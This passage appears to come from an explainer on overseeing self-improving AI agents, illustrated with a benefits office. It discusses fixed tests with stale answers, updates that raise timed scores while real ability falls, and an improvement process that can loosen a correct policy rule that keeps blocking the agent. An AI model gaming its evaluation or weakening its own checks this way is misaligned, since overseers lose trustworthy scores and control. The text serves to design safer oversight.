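### When the fixed test is wrong

Locking a test also preserves any wrong answers in it. Suppose the benefits office's test includes a question from someone who earns $1,880 a month, and the stored answer says that she does not qualify. From 1 January, a new limit means that she does. If the agent then updated its instructions with the new limit, the edit would lose a mark, and the software might reject it. The office can avoid this by having the rule engine supply the expected answer for the relevant date.

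A test can also become too easy. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) compared agents that improved against a fixed set of 76 tasks with agents whose tasks became harder over time. On separate problems, the best agent from the group with harder tasks solved 45.1%, more than either of the two best agents from the fixed-set group. Once an agent had learned to solve a stable part of the fixed set, further changes to the agent mostly preserved those solutions.

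Even a test that nobody tampers with can reward the wrong changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can raise an agent's score on a timed test while the agent's real ability falls. For example, the office might give its agent ten questions and count only correct answers that arrive within a minute.

| Version of the agent | Correct answers within a minute | Correct answers with no time limit |
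|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

The software would accept both updates, although version 3 can answer fewer questions than version 1. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasionally repeating the test with more time for each question.

An editable rule has the opposite problem. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into code that checks every action before it happens. The agent cannot bypass this code while it works, but between rounds of work a separate improvement process can edit both the agent's instructions and the policy code. These edits can fix code that misstates a policy, but they can also loosen a correct rule that keeps blocking the agent. The process uses test tasks to choose which version to keep, so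 a loosened rule could survive if none of the tasks depended on it. The system did complete 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks safely than the best rival method for improving a harness, so allowing edits may help. An office could keep most of that benefit by treating each edit to the policy code as a proposal, with the same automatic checks and approval as any other policy change.

### Changing the test on a schedule

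*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write code, scientific papers and proofs, and a second agent, the evaluator, that grades their work. The evaluator stays fixed for a set period. A new evaluator can then replace it only by doing better on a separate set of examples with known correct answers, such as papers that human reviewers had accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the software discards the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they are not comparable with the new evaluator's scores.

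On a set of programming tasks, the best agent from this method passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed test. The new method also added a code reviewer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the evaluator. The results on scientific papers show more directly how a fixed evaluator can preserve a fault. One reviewer that learned from a fixed set of examples accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The researchers then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, though it agreed with the human decisions less often than the lenient one.

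This method still needs examples with known answers that the agents can't change. These are easy to find for code but scarce for a benefits office. A caseworker can say whether a letter gives the right deadline, but two good caseworkers may disagree about whether it is kind enough. Counting how many drafts caseworkers send without changes would not solve this, because the count also rises when they stop reading carefully.

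Riskier edits should have to pass stricter tests. *Self-Harness* (2026) improved agents by keeping only edits that didn't lower their scores, but it warns that higher-stakes changes need a stronger test. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a rule that an agent writes for itself stays provisional until past cases or new trials show that it does no harm. The benefits office could accept a new opening sentence based on its score alone, but a person should also review an edit that affects how the agent explains appeals.

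The agent should be able to propose changes to the test but not make them. If it finds an outdated answer or a question that no longer matches the law, it can report the problem, and the head of policy can approve a correction. The office should then score the current instructions and the previous version again with the corrected test. Otherwise, a drop from 90% to 85% could make the agent look worse when the test had only become harder. The office should also keep some cases that the agent never sees, and replace them once their answers have appeared in its instructions or notes.
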